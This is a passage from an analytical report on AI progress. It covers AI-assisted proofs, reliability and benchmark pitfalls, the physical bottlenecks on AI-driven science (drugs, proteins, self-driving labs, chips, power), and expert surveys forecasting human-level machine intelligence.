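This leaves very little doubt that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet fully explain why. The code runs to about 17 million lines, which would take a person 197 days to read at one line a second without sleeping. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no human fully understands it. This important result may turn out to have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, which would make it a hard case for David Deutsch's view.

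### Why unreliability matters more outside mathematics

A system that fails ten times out of eleven can still outdo every mathematician if a computer can identify the correct attempt, since the failures use only computing time. Most work can't be checked automatically in this way. For example, an accountant who got one tax return in eleven right would not be useful without a way to tell which one it was.

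METR, a research organisation, measures how reliably AI models complete tasks that it has also timed skilled people doing. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 3 hours at 80%.

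This gap exists partly because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. If the model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50% success rate at 16 hours would imply 80% at about 5 hours. The actual figure is lower, so some kinds of task must also be difficult for the model even when they are short. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates, and a curve through the two published points would give a horizon of a little under half an hour at 95% and under four minutes at 99%. These estimates are rough, because a curve fitted near the middle is unreliable at its ends, but many employers need success rates that high.

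AI systems show the same weakness on ordinary computer tasks. They still complete few of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, although they get through many of the individual steps. Small improvements per step can make a large difference. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time, but one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will do so 78% of the time. Some scores on long tasks are rising quickly. On one set of database-migration tasks, Vellum reports 63.9% for Astra and 42.7% for OpenAI's earlier Sol model. But METR had too few tasks longer than 16 hours to measure the 50% horizon precisely, so its figures can't show whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is closing.

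Outside mathematics, it is also hard to judge what counts as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit the pattern in mathematics, because an agent can notice when a program crashes but may miss that a working program answers the wrong question.

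### Why test scores mislead

In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the early scores were probably too low and aren't directly comparable with later ones. But the errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, GPT-5 Pro's 13% on the full set would have been only 22% on the remaining problems.

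Models may also have trained on the test, or on something very close to it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 in Tier 4, while Epoch withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the other 20. With so few problems, this difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign of a leak.

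Memorization is more of a concern with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100% on it, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score fell to 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of old vulnerabilities, and these can end up in a model's training data. The new version may also be harder, in which case memorization would explain only part of the fall.

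Test designers also prefer questions they can grade. FrontierMath's problems all end in an answer that a program can check, which rules out asking whether a theory is worth developing. Greg Burnham of Epoch argued in May 2026 that the classic style of reasoning test was finished. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, he thinks new tests must give up at least one of four features: they use only text, take little time, are easy to grade, and measure something human experts still do better. A test on which experts still do better must therefore be long, hard to grade or partly visual.

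This biases the evidence in favour of machines, because companies can most easily train models on tasks that a computer can mark. It may be why AI advanced in mathematics, which most people find very difficult, before it advanced in much routine office work. AI's abilities can be uneven even within mathematics, and the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch's podcast in January 2026 that they could stay "jagged" for a long time. Noze notes that Astra led on FrontierMath but came last among the models in OpenAI's own table for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

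### Which of the brain's limits these systems escape

Speed is the clearest case of AI passing human limits. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to write the proof in Lean and check it. The average result in the October release took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Such speed can be expensive. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied it. If the figure is right, the same money could have paid 100 mathematicians $150,000 each for a year.

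A company can also run many copies of an AI system at once, while a person has only one brain. At three hours each, 722 results would take a single copy about 90 days, but many copies working in parallel could produce them sooner. Clark opened his lecture to the International Monetary Fund with this contrast. He listed as his credentials that "there is one of me" and that he had needed almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech.

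The evidence on memory is more mixed. The 2025 result mistakenly hailed as a triumph for GPT-5 was still a feat of search, because the model found papers that a specialist had missed. But the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a model can depend on outside software to remember its own recent work.

Notes of that kind are also a poor substitute for learning on the job. A company normally trains a model and then fixes its connection strengths, so using the model doesn't change them. The model can read in its notes that a repair failed yesterday, which saves a lot of wasted effort. But an apprentice who has repaired 500 engines has more than a list of what went wrong, because practice has changed how they see the next one. A model with notes has to regain its competence each time by reading them. Engineers can retrain the model on its past work, but they do so in batches, and the company's next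 model doesn't automatically learn what a particular customer's office needs.

These results show little about physical skill, since the systems worked through text or a screen. Moravec's *Mind Children* observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He thought evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years refining movement and very little time on abstract reasoning, so reasoning seems difficult to us mainly because we are new to it. The order in which machines have advanced fits his explanation well. A machine has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while people remain far better at working with their hands in unfamiliar places.

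## How fast greater intelligence could change the physical world

A machine that thinks well enough can finish a mathematical proof by itself, because a proof requires little beyond thought and computing time. A new drug or power station also requires materials, equipment and long waits. If people control so little of nature mainly because they haven't found the right ideas, much more capable machines could change the physical world within a few years. If the main obstacles are experiments, factories and permits, such machines would help less, at least at first.

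### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tried to estimate the effect in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares only its title with the critical account of Kurzweil's law. He imagines "powerful AI" that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can order materials and direct experiments. He then asks how much extra intelligence is worth when other things are scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and he lists five things that could similarly hold back a very intelligent machine:

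- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* In a chaotic system, even a far better forecaster can see only slightly further ahead.
- *Human institutions.* Laws, habits and governments slow things down. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, which both worked.
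- *Physical law.* Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei regards physical law as the only absolute limit on what intelligence can do. Over time, an intelligent machine might learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or help build a particle accelerator to supply missing data. He therefore rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

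He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. That period would start only once powerful AI exists, so he is not predicting a date. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, since some experiments have to be repeated and improved however clever the experimenter is.

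Amodei's main evidence is that a few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill, and that many of the discoveries came late. Biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences called CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. However, part of that delay was due to a lack of data. In 2005 researchers recognised that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA. Even a brilliant biologist could not have made that comparison in 1990, because biologists had not yet sequenced enough viruses. Greater intelligence would probably have shortened the delay, but nobody knows by how much.

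### Why new technology spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to change how they work. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and organising workers differently.

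Safety concerns slow change further. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers couldn't let them learn by crashing. A hospital program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on new knowledge about people, because societies won't allow unlimited experiments with drugs or economic policy.

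*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, however fast AI methods improve and even if AI systems can improve themselves. On this view, an intelligence explosion could leave hospitals and farms much as they were until people put the new systems to use there.

Electricity may be a poor guide to AI, though, because an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. An AI system might plan the new layout, train the staff and write the software, but the owner would still bear the cost of closing the factory while builders rebuilt it. Some inventions also spread quickly when people can use them without reorganising much. Health workers gave about nine billion doses of COVID vaccine in 2021, and Amodei notes that effective medicines generally reach patients once they exist.

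*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual change can still differ in kind from earlier ones. This is a reasonable objection to the word "normal", but it gives no reason to expect faster change.

### What happens when thinking takes no time

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes. *Amdahl's law* puts this as a formula:

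speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original total time taken by the accelerated part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years and thinking accounts for 40% of it. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, the programme takes 6.4 years. If thinking becomes instantaneous, the programme still takes six years, which is only 1.7 times as fast as the original and saves less than five months compared with the tenfold speedup.

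Optimists accept the arithmetic but argue that better thinking would also shorten the other 60%, because a team that predicts results well needs fewer tests. The table uses invented figures to illustrate the possible effect.

| Years spent on | Now | Instant thinking | Instant thinking and better predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests in cells and animals | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
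| Trials in patients | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Official review | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Speed-up | | 1.7 | 4 |

The last column is based on the assumptions that researchers need one six-month round of laboratory tests instead of four, and that the drug works well enough to halve the time needed for trials and review. Amodei makes the second assumption too. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that measuring a small benefit takes many patients.

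The number of patients a drug trial needs falls with the square of the drug's benefit. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, statisticians roughly estimate that each group needs 16 ÷ d² patients, where d is the size of the effect relative to the normal variation between patients. Each group needs 400 patients if d is 0.2 but only 25 if d is 0.8, and doctors can recruit 25 much sooner. They still have to wait for the disease to run its course, though. A drug against ageing could take decades to test unless researchers found an early sign that it was working.

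Better predictions would also reduce failures. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites figures from the FDA, the American drug regulator, on how many drugs pass each phase of human trials. About 70% pass the first, 33% the second and 25% to 30% the third, so only 6% to 7% pass all three. If twice as many passed the second phase and the other rates stayed the same, twice as many would pass all three, even if the trials took just as long.

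Moderna's COVID vaccine shows how little time design can take. In January 2020 the company settled on the design two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome, so a perfect designer would have saved at most those two days. Testing and manufacturing took most of the year. Amodei thinks approval, which he says took nine months, should have taken about two months. But the vaccine also relied on decades of earlier research, which more intelligent researchers might have completed sooner.

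Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, not how many can run at once. With millions of capable machines, researchers could pursue thousands of drugs in parallel if they had enough laboratories and patients. Working in parallel helps less when each discovery depends on the last. If a century's progress includes a chain of ten such discoveries, each taking ten years, cutting each to six still leaves 60 years of work. To finish in ten years, researchers would have to make one a year. Amodei's estimate therefore depends on his belief that many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology are independent.

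Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks he describes can't be sped up or avoided. Nobody can be, but machines may still not find a way. The experiments so far give some idea of which steps AI has shortened.

### Proteins and viruses

AlphaFold 2, which Kurzweil cites as an example of progress, is the best example of a prediction replacing a physical step. To find a protein's shape by experiment, researchers often have to grow crystals of it and scan them with X-rays, which can take months or years. The program usually predicts a shape in minutes or hours. Biologists now use the predictions to plan experiments, interpret blurry measurements and design molecules that fit a protein.

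People had already done much of the physical work behind AlphaFold. Its strength comes from specialised data that scientists had collected over decades, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data in 2023 and found errors even in some high-confidence ones. They recommended treating predictions as hypotheses, which speed up experiments but don't replace them. No one has comparable data on what thousands of new drugs do to people over many years, so AlphaFold's success may be hard to repeat for the slowest part of drug development.

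AI can also design new proteins. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude used existing specialist programs to design small proteins that would bind to 15 targets. Claude had a day or two per session, while an expert normally needs weeks or months per target. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them worked, covering 14 of the targets. The success rate was about 27%, compared with the usual 10% to 15%, so fewer laboratory tests were wasted, but testing still takes weeks. Researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively, and binding to a target is only the first step towards a drug.

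In a second test, Claude analysed a chemistry laboratory's raw measurements of one sample in 23 minutes. The laboratory's own report had taken four days, although each measurement takes minutes and the analysis rarely takes more than an hour. Most of the four days was spent waiting for someone to be free. Under Amdahl's law, such waiting counts as time that faster thinking can't save, but running as many copies of a machine as needed could remove much of it.

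Designing a whole organism is harder. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses, according to CAS, a scientific information service. They had to build the designs to find out which ones worked.

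### Drugs in trials

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone further than most drugs designed with AI. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) says the company's AI software chose the protein to block and generated the molecule. People made and tested it. According to DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, a Turkish news report, the early work took 18 months and involved 78 molecules, and the drug was ready for human trials in under two years instead of the usual four or five.

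In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each of the four groups had fewer than 20 patients, so some of the difference could be chance. In September 2026, the first patient received a dose in a larger trial, in which 320 patients take the drug or a placebo for a year. Its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of this phase if all goes well (quoted in Insilico Medicine, 2026). On that schedule, the last stage would take at least twice as long as the early discovery work.

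AIAIAI.FYI reports that by October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. It expected a decision in early 2027 on zasocitinib, the candidate closest to approval, but whether that drug counts as AI-discovered or AI-designed is disputed because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The lack of approvals is weak evidence about the quality of the designs, since most are too recent to have finished their trials. If AI can predict what will work in patients, its drugs should pass phase 2 and phase 3 trials more often than other drugs, but too few have reached those phases to tell.

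### The disputed enzyme

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) describes how the company's scientists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One copy found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of them, similar to the pattern in CRISPR. Anthropic says this kind of analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

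Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the virus copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA, but they don't yet know what the system does or whether it can edit genes. The enzyme was already known, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so Claude's contribution appeared to be the repeats and a neighbouring protein.

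Even that is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already described essentially the same finding in unpublished work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken the work. He suggested the model might somehow have trained on it, but thought it more plausible that Anthropic's experts had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies.

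If either suggestion is right, the case is weak evidence that a machine can make discoveries alone. It is better evidence about speed, because the search took less than a day and nobody disputes that the pattern exists. The work of turning this enzyme pattern into useful knowledge has only begun. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

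### Laboratories that run themselves

In a *self-driving laboratory*, AI chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the result to choose the next. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described one called A-Lab. The team took 58 target materials from databases of computer predictions. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed powders and heated them in furnaces, and another program used X-ray measurements to judge what had formed. The team reported that A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, more than two a day.

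Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions had assigned each element its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, different elements can share the same positions at random, and many of the supposedly new compounds seemed to be known materials of this kind. The program that analysed the X-ray measurements had not reliably distinguished these materials from the predicted ones. The Berkeley team replied that a person could have analysed the measurements more carefully, but that its aim had been to show what an automated laboratory could do.

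The robots did work quickly. The dispute shows that a faster laboratory can also produce mistakes faster if nobody can check its results at the same pace. Lean solved this problem for much of mathematics, but chemists have no equally reliable way to confirm what is in a powder.

Predicting materials is faster still. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them judged stable enough to be worth trying to make. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Even when a material is predicted to be stable, researchers still have to work out how to make it and what it would be good for.

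Clark expects AI systems to speed up work on batteries and fuel cells by operating laboratory equipment remotely. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London quoted by Scripps News, is less hopeful. He thinks robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Both could be right, since a battery laboratory may repeat one procedure thousands of times, while a biologist exploring an unknown enzyme keeps needing new procedures.

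### Chips, power lines and robots

An invention that works in the laboratory changes little until people build it on a large scale. AI companies face this problem because their models run on chips from very expensive factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Such plants rely on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make. ASML sold 44 in 2024. Better chip designs can get more computing from the same factories, but new factories still take years.

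New electricity supply can take as long. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 started operating about five years after applying for a grid connection, compared with less than two years for plants completed in 2008. Much of that time goes on studies, queues and permits, which people could speed up if they chose to. A determined builder can also get round some of these delays. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI fitted out a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, using gas turbines for some of the power. Local opposition is harder to get round, and it has already stopped some American data centres.

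Robots could eventually do much of the building. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, roughly one for every 800 workers in the world. Most of them do fixed tasks in factories and would be useless on a building site. Even if every one could replace a worker, the number of robots would have to double almost ten times to match the human workforce. That number grew by 9% in 2024. At that rate it doubles every eight years, so matching the workforce would take nearly 80 years.

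If robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power supplies they need, the number of robots might double every year and match the human workforce in about ten years. More intelligent machines might well design such robots sooner than people would. But existing factories would still have to build the first generation, and factories have installed only about half a million robots a year since 2021.

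## What expert surveys say, and how they compare with the futurists

Kurzweil, Amodei and their critics each estimate the speed of change from what they think limits it. Since 2012, several groups have instead asked many specialists when they expect human-level machine intelligence. Their main results fall between 2040 and 2061, well after Kurzweil's 2029. But the surveys defined human level differently, and small changes in a question have moved the answers by decades.

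### The main surveys

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, people from two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that science continued without major disruption. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts later used the same term for a much harder test.

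Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied (31%), and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The middle date depends a lot on who replied. The AGI conference-goers made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, because 65% of them answered, compared with 10% of the Greek association. Their median was 2040, while the medians for the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Toby Walsh made a similar complaint in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Only 29 of the 170 came from the list of most cited authors, and he thought that AGI researchers might be predisposed to expect HLMI early.

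The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which polls people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Its researchers use the strict definition of HLMI, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They ask when this will be possible, whether or not anyone uses the machines, and again assume that science continues without disruption.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
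|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey round, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. In eight years the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period of little more than a year in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and the expected date moved 13 years earlier.

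The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with a group of superforecasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from April and May 2026, AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
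- It costs no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. A footnote to the results sets a higher standard of skill for AGI, describing it as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

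Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who chooses to answer a question, not just experts, and forecasters can revise their answers at any time. At the end of 2024, their combined forecast for the first general AI system was about 2031, some eleven years earlier than the date AI researchers gave for HLMI in the same month. Part of that gap comes from the definitions. The Metaculus system has to pass four tests: a long conversation with a judge, an exam covering many subjects, a set of programming problems, and the assembly of a complicated model car. A machine could pass all four and still fall short of HLMI because, for example, it couldn't run a farm more cheaply than a farmer.

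### Beside Kurzweil's dates

The table lists these results with Kurzweil's two dates. His dates are predictions, while each of the others is the date when a group's combined or median forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Who made the forecast, and when | Date | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | 2029 | Machines match human intelligence, with a text conversation as the test |
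| Metaculus forecasters, end of 2024 | 2031 | One system passes four set tests |
| Specialists in four groups, 2012–13 | 2040 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply |
| Kurzweil, since 2005 | 2045 | The singularity, which he now describes as people merging with machines |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 2047 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply |
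| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 | Machines could carry out every occupation |

Kurzweil predicts that machines will match people by 2029, as judged by conversation. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a harder test because it also includes physical work such as surgery and plumbing, so someone could agree with him about 2029 and still expect HLMI in 2042. Even so, researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, two years before Kurzweil's date, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of the survey.

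Müller and Bostrom describe a poll at an AGI conference in 2009 whose question was the closest to Kurzweil's own. Its 21 respondents gave 2040 as the date by which a machine had a 50% chance of passing the Turing test.

A recent poll that used an easier definition of AGI produced dates much closer to Kurzweil's. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, and Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, which puts the median answer between 2029 and 2031. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result suggests that much of the gap between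 Kurzweil and the experts comes from how they define human level.

The surveys described here have no counterpart to Kurzweil's 2045 date, because none asks when people will merge with machines or when nonbiological thinking will extend human minds millions of times over. It is therefore a coincidence that 2045 falls between the HLMI dates of 2042 and 2047. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* mentions both 2045 and 2047, but it also warns that the researchers were estimating what machines will be able to do, not when they will take control.

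### How wording moves the date

The 2023 respondents put HLMI at 2047 and full automation of labour at 2116, a difference of 69 years. The team assigned the questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking a more cautious group about full automation. The gap also doesn't make logical sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation.

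Vive USA explains the gap by noting that jobs need not disappear as soon as machines outperform people, but the respondents were estimating what machines could do, not what employers would choose. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey. The researchers who ran it say the reason is unclear, though Portfolio reports that they think definitions and wording play a part. The order of the questions is another plausible cause. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider several particular jobs, including one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. A specific job brings difficulties to mind more readily than the abstract phrase "every task". Considering these jobs may have made respondents more realistic, or led them to dwell on one that is unusually hard to automate.

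Forecasts depend heavily on the last few tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked people at three AI conferences when machines would be able to do given shares of the work that humans are paid for. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years, but 99% only in 50 years. HLMI requires 100%, so a respondent's date for it depends on the task they expect machines to master last.

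Changing only the format of a question can change experts' forecasts. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two formats for questions about dates. With *fixed probabilities*, respondents name the year by which they expect a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of an event. With *fixed years*, they give the chance that it will happen within a stated number of years. Both formats measure points on the same curve, so the answers should agree, but in 2016 they did not. Among researchers given fixed probabilities, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years away, but among those given fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%.

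Nobody knows which version of the question better reflects what respondents believe. Asking when the chance will reach 50% may suggest that it will do so at some point, while asking about a particular year lets a doubtful respondent give a low probability. AI Impacts asks both ways and combines the answers, so its published dates lie between the two. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, which may have made their dates somewhat earlier.

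The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys have a different problem, because they often ask panelists to predict what the panel itself will think. In 2025 the institute described three possible states of AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would say that each was the closest match. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) calls this a 23% chance of that scenario, as the institute itself did at first, but the two quantities are different. An expert who was certain that AI in 2030 would be a borderline case, with 23% of the panel choosing the fastest scenario, would answer 23% while seeing no chance that the panel as a whole would choose it. The institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out.

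*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) also objects to the answer choices. It argues that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so an expert who expected much less had no suitable choice. The institute's AGI question doesn't use these scenarios, but it depends on the panel's future opinion, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2050.

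### What a single date hides

The 50% date in an AI Impacts survey is the year in which the researchers' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%. The team calculates it by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. This doesn't mean that half the researchers expect HLMI by then. If three researchers give chances of 95%, 35% and 20% for the same year, the average is 50%, although two of the three think HLMI will probably not have arrived.

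In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey answers, giving equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations. He found that the median expert gave a 20% chance that machines would be able to perform all tasks and occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends quoting both dates because a single year suggests a precision that the answers don't have. Experts also disagree widely. For 2048, a quarter gave a chance of 1% or less, and another quarter gave 60% or more.

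The answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey were just as spread out. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 and very late answers pulled the mean up. Seven people answered "never" for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance, and the means exclude those answers.

Experts still disagree when the questions are narrower. Wladawsky-Berger reports that experts on the institute's panel forecast what share of sales of newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The top quarter forecast 50%, and the bottom quarter 10%.

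The panel's 2050 date for AGI also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which has a median estimated probability of 80%. Multiplying medians is only roughly legitimate, but it puts the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance by then is 60%. The overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s, about fifteen years later than the HLMI date from December 2024, even though the panel answered more recently and its definition of AGI doesn't require physical work.

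### What experts expect after human level

Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines would be to greatly surpass every human in most professions once HLMI, as they defined it, existed. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. For the thirty-year period, people from the AGI conferences gave 90%, while the most cited authors gave 50%.

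AI Impacts also asks how likely machines are to become "vastly better" than people at all professions, meaning either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. In 2022 the median answers were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. The two-year median was again 10% in 2023. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi calls that answer senseless. He argues that a machine that could do everything better than a person, with a completely different design, would be vastly rather than slightly better from the first day.

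He is probably right about most tasks, since machines would have overtaken people at those long before. But HLMI arrives only when machines overtake people at the last task, and their lead there may be very small. A low chance for the first two years is therefore defensible. The thirty-year answer is harder to explain. If computation kept getting cheaper at the sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil reports, the hardware behind such a machine would cost about a third as much after two years and less than a millionth as much after thirty. A researcher who puts the thirty-year chance at 60% must either expect prices to stop falling or not have considered what "cheaper" implies.

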